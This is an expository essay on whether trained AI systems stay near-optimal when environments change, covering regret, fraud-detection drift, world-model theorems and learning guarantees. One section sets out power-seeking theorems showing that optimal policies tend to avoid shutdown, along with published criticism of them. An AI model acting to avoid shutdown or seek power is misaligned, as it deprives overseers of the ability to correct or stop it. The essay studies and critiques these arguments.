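# Whether trained AI systems can be expected to be near-optimal in changing environments

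## What near-optimal means when the environment changes

An agent is near-optimal when it performs almost as well as the best alternative available to it. Many arguments about advanced AI start from the premise that trained systems will be near-optimal and draw conclusions about how such systems must reason or what they must know. The premise is easiest to state for a stationary environment, where transition and reward probabilities stay the same over time. Most environments where people use AI are non-stationary. When the environment changes, "the best alternative" can mean several things, and an agent can perform almost as well as one of them but much worse than another.

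In fraud detection, a shopping or travel site receives a payment request and has to let it through, ask the customer for more verification, or block it. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe how sites like their employer, Booking.com, make that decision with a model fitted to past transactions and a set of rules from human investigators. Suppose a company fits its model to last year's transactions and runs it this year. The system's policy is the rule that takes it from what it observes to one of the three responses. In general, a policy determines what an agent does in each situation, and it may depend on everything the agent has seen so far.

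Every decision earns a reward, which here might be the fraud prevented minus the income lost by turning away honest customers. The return is the sum of the rewards over a period, and a policy's value is the return it earns on average. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimal policy as one that maximises this value. The optimum is the value that such a policy reaches. Someone has to choose the reward first, which is difficult. For example, Tax and colleagues point out that a company can't easily put a price on the damage a wrong decision does to its reputation.

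Regret is the performance an agent loses by comparison with a stated better policy. Write $V(\pi)$ for the value of the agent's policy and $V(c)$ for the value of the comparison policy. Then

$$\text{regret} = V(c) - V(\pi), \qquad \text{normalised regret} = 1 - \frac{V(\pi)}{V(c)},$$

where the normalised version takes $c$ to be the best policy in whatever set is under discussion. If the best detector would have saved €100,000 in a month and the company's detector saved €95,000, regret is €5,000 and normalised regret is 5%. The percentage depends on where zero lies. Add €900,000 of ordinary profit to both figures and the same €5,000 shrinks to half a per cent.

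A system's score can fall without its regret rising. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a transaction dataset and ran it unchanged on four later windows of 59,054 transactions each. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the last. Ozechi also trained detectors of the same type on the later windows, and the best of them scored 0.30 in the first window and 0.22 in the last. Relative to those scores, the old detector's normalised regret was about 10% in the first window and 9% in the last. Most of the decline also affected the newer detectors, probably in part because fraud was rarer in the later windows, which tends to lower F1 whatever the detector does. The exact percentages are not reliable, because they come from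 one dataset, a weak detector and F1 scores rounded to two decimals.

Larger drops in performance are ambiguous in the same way. In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a model's average precision fell sharply, from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 on a later period in which illicit transactions were also scarcer. Average precision summarizes how well a model ranks illicit transactions above legitimate ones. How much of the drop is regret depends on what a better detector would have scored on the same later period.

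### Four comparisons

We could compare a trained system with the best policy for its training environment. For the fraud detector, that is the policy that would have done best on last year's transactions. Training bears most directly on this comparison, and sometimes no other is needed. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a racing agent that beat champion human players of the game Gran Turismo with a fixed controller. Opponents varied from race to race, but the physics, the available actions and the definition of winning stayed the same, so a policy that was excellent in the simulator remained excellent afterwards.

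The best single fixed policy in deployment is a different benchmark. An analyst could find it at the end of this year by looking at all of the year's transactions and picking the one set of blocking criteria that would have done best if the company had applied it all year. In the simplest problems, the policy is a single action. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) calls this benchmark the static oracle.

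The static oracle takes the best fixed action throughout, while a dynamic oracle knows every change in advance and makes the best choice at each moment. Regret against the dynamic oracle is called dynamic regret. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) defines it, for repeated choices among a few actions, as the expected reward from always taking the currently best action minus what the learner earned. The two oracles can earn very different rewards. If two actions swap payoffs of 1 and 0 every day, sticking to either one earns half of what the dynamic oracle earns, however long this continues, yet has no regret against the best fixed action. Besbes and colleagues conclude more generally that small regret against the static oracle guarantees nothing about regret against the dynamic one.

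A fourth comparison is with the best policy available under stated limits on information and computation, since no real agent is clairvoyant. In fraud detection, for example, Tax and colleagues report that outside notice of a fraud, such as from a card issuer, can take days or weeks to arrive, and that the company never learns for certain whether a payment its system blocked was fraudulent. Even a perfect statistician would lose money under those conditions. If only information is limited, and there is a prior (a probability for each possible environment), the best policy is the Bayes-optimal one, which has the best expected performance given that prior and the observations so far.

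Limited computation further reduces the set of policies available to an agent. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, ask which policies an agent can reach with its own learning rule and resources. They give the example of a checkers program that these limits don't constrain, because it has provably solved the game and has nothing left to learn. They argue that for most deployed systems, the world is too complex for the agent to reach the optimal policy, and the best agent never stops adjusting.

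From here on, near-optimal means having small regret against this last benchmark, the best policy under stated limits. This benchmark is the fairest of the four but also the easiest to abuse. If the limits are tight enough, the only policy an agent could have followed is the one it did follow, so every agent counts as optimal. We therefore have to base the limits on the data the agent receives and its computing budget, and set them before anyone looks at how it performed.

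### Four kinds of change

Some environments change only once. For example, a site redesigns its payment page, and its data look different from that day on but don't shift again. A learner can adapt to a single shift and stay adapted.

Other environments switch among regimes that recur. Holiday shopping returns every year, and Tax and colleagues note that fraudsters occasionally retry old attacks to see whether the system still catches them. Old knowledge stays useful in these environments, and a company that retrains only on the latest data loses some of it.

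When an environment never stops drifting, no fixed policy stays optimal. Behdin and colleagues mention an industrial robot arm that repeats one task all day. The job looks stationary, but the joints wear, and the arm loses a little accuracy each month. A policy that was right in spring is slightly wrong by autumn, and its replacement will become outdated too.

Change is endogenous when the agent's own behaviour, or others' response to it, causes it, and exogenous when it would have happened whatever the agent did, as with the seasons. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, define the form caused by others' responses, in which deploying a policy leads other agents to adapt, and their adaptation alters the transitions or rewards the policy faces. For example, a fraudster whose payment fails changes the attack until it works.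 Endogenous change can be a jump or a slow drift, so it overlaps with the patterns of timing above. It also makes the benchmark less clear, because a clairvoyant who had blocked different payments would have faced different attacks.

An environment can also change a good deal while the best policy stays roughly the same. In Ozechi's data, between 54% and 70% of the input features had shifted detectably in each later window, but tests found no change in how the features related to fraud.

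### Frozen and updated systems

A system is frozen if its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during deployment. The Gran Turismo controller is frozen, and so is a fraud model between retrainings.

A frozen system can still adapt through its context or memory. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user typed earlier in the conversation, and many products also save notes externally and read them in later sessions. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes both of these from changes to the parameters. (It uses "frozen" only for systems that don't adapt at all, which is narrower than the sense used above.) A frozen system learns during training how to adapt in context. If its training tasks never changed midway, it may never have learned to notice change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*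 (2026) raises this possibility for agents that meet changing tasks only at test time.

Some systems' parameters keep changing while people use them. Behdin and colleagues' main example is Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it on users' reactions and release new versions throughout the day. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

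Deployed frontier models in 2026 are usually frozen systems that adapt in context. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a standard cycle in which the developer trains, freezes, evaluates and then deploys a model, and conversations with users do not change its weights. It also notes that developers disclose little about how often they make updates, so outsiders partly have to trust that the weights stay fixed. In December 2026, Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) still described the reasoning models that companies use as unable to learn continuously from the organisation around them, but the article profiles a start-up that sells a remedy.

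AI products have started to adapt to their users through memory. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* reports that ChatGPT retains details about its users and that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences. The Indian Express' *What is the 'Muse Wonder' model* reports Meta's claim that the model, released in October 2026, keeps a user's context for weeks or months. Changing a model's weights after release is still mostly a research topic. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one experiment from November 2026 in which a mid-sized model edited its own weights and gained at most 6.6 percentage points on held-out maths problems. The newspaper found no independent replication.

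One can reasonably object to calling these systems frozen, because developers replace their models every few months, and Tax and colleagues say that e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain daily. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining counts as a learning rule but object that people outside the agent decide when it happens. A company together with its models may therefore track a changing world tolerably well even though each model alone does not update its parameters. Whether "the agent" is near-optimal can depend on whether the term refers to the model alone or to the company and its models together.

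### A two-action example

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. During training, action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.5. Training ends with the policy "always A", which is exactly optimal for that environment, and the developer freezes the policy. After release, A's chance of success falls by 0.02 a month while B's stays at 0.5, so after $t$ months A succeeds with probability $0.6 - 0.02t$.

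At month 5, the two actions are equally likely to succeed. At month 10, A succeeds with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.5, so the agent's normalised regret for that month is $1 - 0.4/0.5 = 20\%$. The table gives this monthly figure and two running totals, which start at month 0 and assume the same number of decisions each month.

| Month | A | B | Normalised regret that month, against the best action | Total so far, against the best fixed action | Total so far, against the best action each month |
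|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 20% | 0% | 5.2% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 40% | 10% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 60% | 20% | 22.2% |

In month 10, the agent is losing a fifth of the achievable performance, yet its total regret against the best fixed action is zero because A's early lead exactly offsets its later deficit. Someone who reports only that total will call the agent optimal. The agent will also have zero regret against "always A", the best policy for the training environment, in every month until A stops working altogether, since that is the policy it follows.

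The comparison under limited information depends on how much the agent observes. Suppose it doesn't initially know that A is declining and learns only from successes and failures. At month 6 the gap between the actions is 0.02, and it takes roughly 5,000 trials of each to separate them by two standard errors. At month 10 the gap is 0.10, and it takes about 200 trials of each. An agent that makes ten decisions a month and stays with A could hardly have known to switch. An agent that makes a million a day and also stays with A has the same policy and the same dynamic regret, but it had enough data to know to switch.

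The agent does badly here because its frozen policy neither anticipates the drift nor responds to it. Freezing alone would not cause this, since a frozen policy of "A until month 5, then B" would have no dynamic regret.

The amount of change also depends on how one counts it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count how often the best action changes, which in this example is once. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) instead adds up the movement in the rewards, which comes to 0.2 by month 10. The same total can come from gradual or sudden change, and the timing greatly affects how much the frozen agent loses. With one decision a month, it loses 0.3 expected successes by month 10 under the gradual decline. If A had fallen by the whole 0.2 in the first month, it would have lost 1.0.

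### The training argument and the selection argument

According to the training argument, a trained system should act almost as well as possible in the environments it later faces, because training adjusts its parameters to raise its measured performance and developers keep adding data and computation as long as performance improves.

The selection argument applies regardless of how a system was built. Developers, companies and users abandon agents that do worse than their rivals and copy or expand those that do better, so after enough competition the remaining agents should be near-optimal.

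## Theorems that assume near-optimal agents

Several of the arguments that start from near-optimal agents are mathematical theorems. John Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) gave this family its name. A selection theorem describes properties of the agents that a broad class of environments will select for, such as whether they have one goal or several. It doesn't have to mention selection, and may only prove that for every strategy lacking a certain feature, a better one exists. We would then expect selection to favour the better strategy, all else equal. Such a proof describes the best performers, so a separate argument has to show that real agents are among them.

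### Optimal policies and power

Some researchers expect intelligent agents to seek power whatever their goals, because power helps with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a reward for each state, and actions that move the agent between states with fixed probabilities. In their main example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. The right-hand room has two states where the agent can stay forever.

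They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from some distribution, $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest value the agent can get starting from $s$, and $R(s)$ is the reward for already being in $s$. The discount factor $\beta$ sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to this one's. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can choose between the two permanent places on the right has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

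The main proof swaps rewards. If a reward function makes going left strictly best, exchanging the rewards of the left-hand states with those of matching states on the right makes going right strictly best, because the right-hand room offers everything the left-hand room does and more. Every arrangement of rewards that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so going right is best for at least as many arrangements as going left. A related argument shows that agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In the example, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the arrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised that minimum to three-quarters.

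Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only optimal policies in finite problems and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. A simplified example, not from their paper, shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose an agent chooses between shutdown and two other permanent states, all with independent random rewards between 0 and 1. Shutdown is optimal for a third of reward functions. An agent with normalised regret of up to $\delta$ might accept shutdown for a fraction $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}(1-\delta)$ of reward functions, which is 37% when $\delta = 0.05$ and 67% when $\delta = 0.5$. In this example, a small amount of regret preserves the tendency to avoid shutdown, but a large amount could reverse it.

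Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but disputes that it supports an argument for catastrophe. Such an argument must show that many kinds of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, while the theorems show only a tendency to keep options open. As an example, Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

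He also objects to counting reward functions. An agent maximises its own rewards, so we learn little about what it will do from how it would act if someone rearranged them. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland, or agents would see that its states are all much alike, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to how agents would treat shutdown.

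One reply is that an agent rewarded for work in the outside world loses that reward in Dreamland just as it does at shutdown, so it has reason to avoid both. On this view, the danger comes from the kinds of goals developers actually give agents. This is reasonable, but it abandons the counting argument, as Thorstad says any such reply must. Turner and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism. They agree that designers try to choose good reward functions, which a count of all arrangements ignores, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that different rewards train different internal goals into an agent, so that most reward settings would produce power-seeking. Thorstad (2024) answers in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that this goes far beyond what they proved, and he is right that the conjecture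 needs its own evidence.

### World models and bounded regret

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know in order to achieve many different goals. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. They assume that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best policy for that goal, which means its normalised regret is at most $\delta$.

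Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out how its environment behaves. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let $\hat P$ be the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 400$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the error is at most about 0.036. The agent's policy therefore encodes a world model (an approximation of these transition probabilities), even if nobody designed the agent to have one. The result holds only for agents that can pursue goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for every immediate goal but whose choices give no information about the probabilities.

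A limit on regret for every goal is a strong assumption, and the agents in the paper's experiment didn't satisfy it. They trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. But the average error in the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest goal depth an agent could handle with an average regret of 0.04. This suggests that good average performance might be enough to recover an accurate model.

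### Nayebi's average-regret version

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version for average regret, which also covers agents that choose at random among actions. The proof treats each goal as a bet. For a given state, action and possible next state, the agent will take the action in that state $n$ times, and an attempt succeeds if it leads to the given next state. Before starting, the agent must bet on whether there will be at most $k$ successes or more than $k$.

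Now repeat the bet for every $k$ from 0 to $n$. A good agent bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is low and switches to "at most $k$" near the middle of the distribution of successes. If the transition probability is 0.3 and $n$ is 400, the switch comes at about 120. Dividing the switching point by $n$ gives an estimate of the probability. Nayebi's Theorem 1 limits the average error of these estimates:

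$$\text{mean error} \le \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\delta}{c} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\right), \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}, \qquad c = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

The mean error is the average gap between estimated and true transition probabilities over all combinations of state, action and next state. Each bet has $n$ attempts, and $\delta$ is now an upper limit on the agent's normalised regret averaged over all bets. The last term is a remainder that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

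Whoever applies the theorem chooses the margin $\gamma$, between 0 and 1/2, which determines $t$ and $c$. A bet is close if its better side wins with probability below $1/2 + \gamma$, and clear otherwise. Choosing the wrong side of a close bet adds little regret, so an agent can have low regret and still make errors on close bets. The first term allows for these errors. The second term comes from clear bets, where always choosing the wrong side results in normalised regret of at least $c$, so an agent with low average regret can't do it often.

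If $\gamma = 0.25$, $n = 400$ and $\delta = 0.05$, then $t \approx 1.73$ and $c \approx 0.67$, so the first term is 0.087 and the second is 0.075. Their sum is about 0.16, and the remainder is below 0.01 given the constants in the proof.

An error of 0.16 is large for a probability. Someone who knows nothing about the agent could guess that every transition has probability zero. The probabilities of the possible next states sum to one, so in an environment with $S$ states this guess has a mean error of $1/S$, which is already below 0.16 with seven states. More attempts tighten the bound, but it always stays above $\delta$ because $c$ is less than 1. With 20 or more states, 5% average regret therefore does not guarantee a model more accurate than guessing zero, at least by this measure. The recovered model may be much more accurate than the bound implies, as it was in the experiment by Richens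 and colleagues.

### Where drift breaks the proof

Richens and colleagues assume a stationary environment, as does Nayebi's Theorem 1. The analysis below, which drops that assumption from Nayebi's proof, is unpublished.

The proof treats the number of successes as binomial, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of the same coin. This step fails if the transition probability drifts during the $n$ attempts, because there is then no single probability to recover. Suppose the probability falls steadily from 0.9 on the first attempt to 0.1 on the 400th. An agent that knows this schedule and bets perfectly will switch sides near 200 successes, which gives an estimate of 0.5, the average over all the attempts. The agent has zero regret, but the estimate is 0.4 too high for the environment at the end.

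The agent may also control when it makes its attempts. If the probability of success falls with time, an agent can hurry when it bets on many successes and wait when it bets on few. The best chances of winning the two bets may then not add up to one, but the proof relies on that sum when it converts regret into a limit on wrong bets.

Including the date in the description of the state restores stationarity for changes that recur, such as the seasons, provided the agent can see which season it is. But both theorems also require every state to be reachable from every other, and an agent can't return to an earlier date, so they still don't cover drift in one direction.

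Richens and colleagues also describe an earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt (2024), that addresses change more directly. It shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such shifts takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment. For example, an agent can predict that two gauges will rise together without knowing which one drives the other, but it needs to know this to predict what happens when someone disconnects one of them. Low regret on many goals before a shift therefore doesn't show that an agent knows what it will need afterwards. The 2024 theorem also assumes that the agent adapts successfully, so it doesn't show whether training produces such agents.

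### Mixtures of regimes

Nayebi also has a corollary about environments with several hidden regimes. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but come from different regimes, and the clearly better bet in one regime is clearly worse in the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories will bet the same way in both, so it must do badly in at least one. When we sample pairs of histories and tests, the agent's memory is the same after two such histories in at most a fraction $2\delta/c$ of cases, where $\delta$ is its average regret on the sampled histories. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, the bound is 15%.

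This covers one important kind of change. If fraudsters alternate between a few known attacks, a detector with low regret across all of them must track which attack is under way, at least when the right decision depends on it. A system with frozen weights can do this through its context.

The guarantee weakens when the regimes are more alike. In the earlier example of two actions, action A's chance of success fell from 0.6 to 0.4. A bet on A's next attempt is only 0.1 away from a coin flip in either regime, so $\gamma$ can be at most 0.1, and the limit on missed cases rises to 30%. The corollary also assumes that the mixture of regimes is fixed and that the agent has low regret on that same mixture. It therefore doesn't cover an attack that was never in the mixture, or how quickly an agent notices a switch.

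### From low regret to real agents

All of these theorems show that if an agent is optimal or has low regret, something follows about its behaviour or knowledge. None of them shows that training produces such an agent, and whether competition does is a separate question.

The theorems also imply that if nobody can learn an accurate model of an environment, no agent can have low regret on long sequences of goals there. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion and say that agents in such domains will need to learn during deployment, and that how fast they can interact with the world limits this learning. So in environments that are hard to predict, the theorems give a reason to doubt that agents will be near-optimal.

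In an online exchange with Turner, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected more broadly that it is misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He argued that the optimal human, judged by reproductive fitness, would probably be born knowing enormous amounts of information, but that this doesn't help predict what people do. He also argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computation. He compared optimal policies in small models to a cheat sheet, which can be mistaken for skill only when the problem is very simple.

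Turner initially disagreed, pointing out that some training algorithms provably converge to the optimal policy. He conceded that those proofs apply to methods that store a separate entry for every state, which nobody uses for serious problems. He also defended the optimal case as a simplified problem worth solving first. His best reply assumes only that the agent can find policies at least as good as the ones we can think of, which is a much weaker premise than optimality. If people can see that most goals are easier to achieve without being shut down, then a more intelligent agent can see it too. Ngo answered that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward function used to train it, so a theorem about reward functions may not describe the agent's goals.

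Turner later added a note saying that Ngo had been right and that not listening to him had greatly reduced the impact of Turner's own work. He still thinks the theorems imply something interesting about agents that plan with internal goals, but no longer thinks they do so about optimal policies for a reward function. To apply them to a trained system, we would then need evidence that it has such goals and plans well enough to pursue them as its environment changes.

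## What training guarantees, and for which environments

The training argument has a weak form and a strong form. According to the weak form, training leads a system to the best policy for its training environment, and the system also does well after release if the world still resembles that environment. According to the strong form, a system trained on many environments, including ones that change, should learn how to adapt and therefore stay near-optimal even when the world changes after release.

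### Convergence in a fixed environment

Support for the weak form comes from convergence proofs. One of the best known is for Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how good each action is in each state. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, consider an agent in a Markov decision process that keeps a table with one entry $Q(x,a)$ for each state $x$ and action $a$. The entry estimates the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes $a$ in $x$ and acts optimally afterwards. When the agent takes action $a$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $y$, it updates the entry:

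$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\big[r + \beta \max_b Q(y,b)\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is the discount factor, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence.

Watkins and Dayan prove that the entries converge to their correct values with probability 1, so the agent ends up with an optimal policy if it always picks the action with the highest entry. They assume that rewards are bounded, that the environment's probabilities never change, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must also shrink at the right rate. If $\alpha_i$ is the step size on the $i$-th trial of a given action in a given state, then

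$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition lets the estimate recover from any starting value. The second makes the noise in individual trials average out. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both. Watkins and Dayan admit that infinitely many trials may seem a strong requirement, but say no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions.

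The proof shows why the environment has to stay fixed. Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each experience on a card and stacking the cards with the latest on top, so that the deck can stand in for the environment. To simulate taking action $a$ in state $x$, they deal from the top, and at each card that records $a$ in $x$, they flip a coin that lands heads with probability equal to that card's step size. The simulated result is the one on the first card whose coin lands heads. The table of entries is always exactly optimal for this artificial environment, which comes to resemble the real one as the deck grows. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, all matching cards have the same chance of being used. If the real environment changes halfway through, half of the cards describe the old environment, and the table is optimal for a blend of the old and the new.

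Shrinking steps therefore delay later corrections. Humphrys explains in his notes on the algorithm that one more sample of an action barely changes the average once the agent has many. In the earlier example, action A's chance of success starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.02 a month, while B's stays at 0.5. Suppose the agent averages all its results, had a year of training before the decline began, and tries A equally often every month. After $t$ months of decline, its estimate for A is about $0.6 - 0.01t^2/(12+t)$, which takes 17 months to fall below 0.5. B has been the better action since month 5, and by month 17 A succeeds only 26% of the time. A constant step size would let the agent respond sooner, but it violates the second condition, so noise would keep disturbing the estimates.

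Large models are trained under conditions far from these. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so an update that improves its behaviour in one situation can worsen it in another. Watkins showed in 1989 that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. A language model also can't visit every state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{47}$ possible passages of just ten tokens, and almost none of them appear in training even once. Large models often perform well anyway, but the Q-learning proof doesn't explain why.

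We also can't fix the proof by redefining the state. Gazi and colleagues note that any environment becomes a Markov decision process if the state includes the agent's entire history. But a history never recurs in a single long deployment, so the agent can't repeatedly try every action in every state.

Gazi and colleagues say that deep reinforcement learning has succeeded mainly where the agent could practise extensively, often in an accurate simulator, and where the core of the problem hardly changed. They contrast this with phone apps that learn when to send someone health advice. Such an app gets few chances to experiment, because people delete apps that bother them. The technology and the way people respond to it also change within a few years.

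### From training error to deployment error

Even if training works perfectly, the weak form still needs a link between training and deployment. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, provide one for classifiers that give yes-or-no answers. Their example is a spam filter that a company trains on the email of current users and then gives to a new user, who receives different email. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of filter $h$ on the training domain $S$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate on the new domain $T$. Then

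$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The distance $d(S,T)$ depends on the set of classifiers that training could have chosen. Two classifiers in this set may disagree more often on $S$ than on $T$, or less often. The largest difference between these two disagreement rates, over all pairs in the set, is $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of errors on $S$ and $T$ that a single classifier in the set can achieve.

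The proof compares $h$ with this joint classifier. Their disagreement rate on $S$ is at most the sum of their error rates there. Their disagreement rate on $T$ can exceed the rate on $S$ by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$. Adding the joint classifier's error rate on $T$ gives the bound.

Suppose the filter makes errors on 2% of the old users' email, the best joint filter makes errors on 1% of the old users' email and 2% of the new user's, and half the distance is 10%. The filter's error rate on the new user's email is then at most 2 + 10 + (1 + 2) = 15%. It could be far lower, since a large distance doesn't always lead to a large error.

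Developers usually don't know the distance before deployment. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabeled samples by training a classifier to tell which domain each example came from. The better this classifier does, the further apart the domains are. But the samples have to come from both domains, and a company that releases a fraud detector in December has no transactions from the following June. The joint error is even harder to measure, because that also requires correct labels from the new domain. Ben-David and colleagues mostly assume it is small, but this assumption fails if the same message counts as spam for one user but not for another.

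Even samples from the new domain don't always give a useful bound on the error there, because the estimated distance between the domains has a margin of error. The margin grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a set of classifiers can fit. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million samples from each domain, the formula gives a margin of 0.68 at 95% confidence. An error rate can't exceed 1, so for flexible models the bound may rule out few possible error rates.

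The same theory gives a reason to keep retraining. If the learner puts 40% of the weight on errors in the new domain and 60% on errors in the old one, the distance and the joint error count for only 60% as much. But a new user has marked only a few messages as spam, so estimates from them are noisy. The bound also treats the new domain as fixed. If fraudsters respond to the detector, the distance depends on which detector the company deploys.

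### Varied training and robustness

Developers can prepare AI systems for change by varying the training environment. Gazi and colleagues report that the racing agent for Gran Turismo trained against a population of different opponents, not just copies of itself, so that it would be more robust to how others drive.

Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, tested how much variation helps. They evolved small neural networks to balance two poles on a moving cart, and varied the slope of the ground, its friction and the starting position. In some experiments the set of conditions stayed fixed throughout, while in others it changed every generation or every 100 generations. They then tested the networks in 1,000 random conditions. Networks evolved under changing conditions did better than those evolved under fixed ones,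 even when the fixed set was large, and changing the conditions every 100 generations worked best. Milano and colleagues think useful mutations need time to spread before the conditions change again.

The test conditions came from the same ranges as the training conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks would work on, for example, a steeper slope than any in training. The experiment also measured robustness, meaning that the same network works in many conditions, whereas the strong form of the training argument is about systems that get better at a new environment as they observe it.

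### Learning to adapt

Memory-based meta-learning trains a system to do this. The developer samples an environment from some distribution, and the network acts or makes predictions in it for a number of steps, with a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The developer then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its total loss over all the steps, and repeats the process with a new environment. The developer doesn't give the network the environment's identity, but the network's later predictions will be better if it infers this from earlier observations. After training, the developer can freeze the parameters, and the network will still adapt through its memory.

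The network that minimises this loss is Bayes-optimal for the training mixture, as Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. Let $\psi(\tau)$ be the probability of sampling environment $\tau$, and $\tau(x)$ the probability that $\tau$ produces the sequence of observations $x$. Over the whole of training, sequences appear with probability

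$$\xi(x) = \sum_\tau \psi(\tau)\,\tau(x).$$

Suppose the network gives sequence $x$ the probability $\rho(x)$, and its loss is $-\log \rho(x)$. Its average loss exceeds that of a predictor that uses $\xi$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\log\frac{\xi(x)}{\rho(x)}\right] \ge 0.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if $\rho = \xi$. The best possible network therefore predicts exactly as $\xi$ does, and predicting with $\xi$ is the same as starting from the prior $\psi$ and updating it by Bayes' rule after each observation.

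For example, suppose half of the training environments are coins that land heads 80% of the time and half are coins that land heads 20% of the time. Before the first flip, the best prediction is a 50% chance of heads. After one head, there is an 80% chance that the coin is the first kind, so the best prediction is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$. After two heads, it is about 76%. A network that minimises its loss has to output these probabilities, even though its developer never programmed Bayes' rule into it.

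A network without memory would have to give the same prediction after every history. Genewein and colleagues prove that such a network can't match the Bayesian predictor in general, no matter how large it is.

A similar argument applies to actions. If training maximises total reward averaged over the mixture, the best policy is by definition the Bayes-optimal one. This policy also explores the right amount, since trying an unfamiliar action early can lead to more reward later in the episode.

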